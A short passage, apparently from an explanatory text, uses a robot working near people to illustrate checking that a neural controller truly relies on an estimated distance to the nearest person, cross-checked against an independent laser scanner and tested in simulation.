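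For example, the designers of a robot that works near people could make its controller depend on an estimated distance to the nearest person, compare that estimate with a measurement from an independent laser scanner, and stop the robot if the two disagree. The controller has to use the estimate to compute the robot's movements. If the network only produces the estimate as an extra output, as the orbit network did with angular momentum, the estimate could be accurate while the controller relies on something else. Designers should therefore reduce the estimate in simulation to confirm that the robot slows down, and check that the controller has no other route from the camera to the motors.
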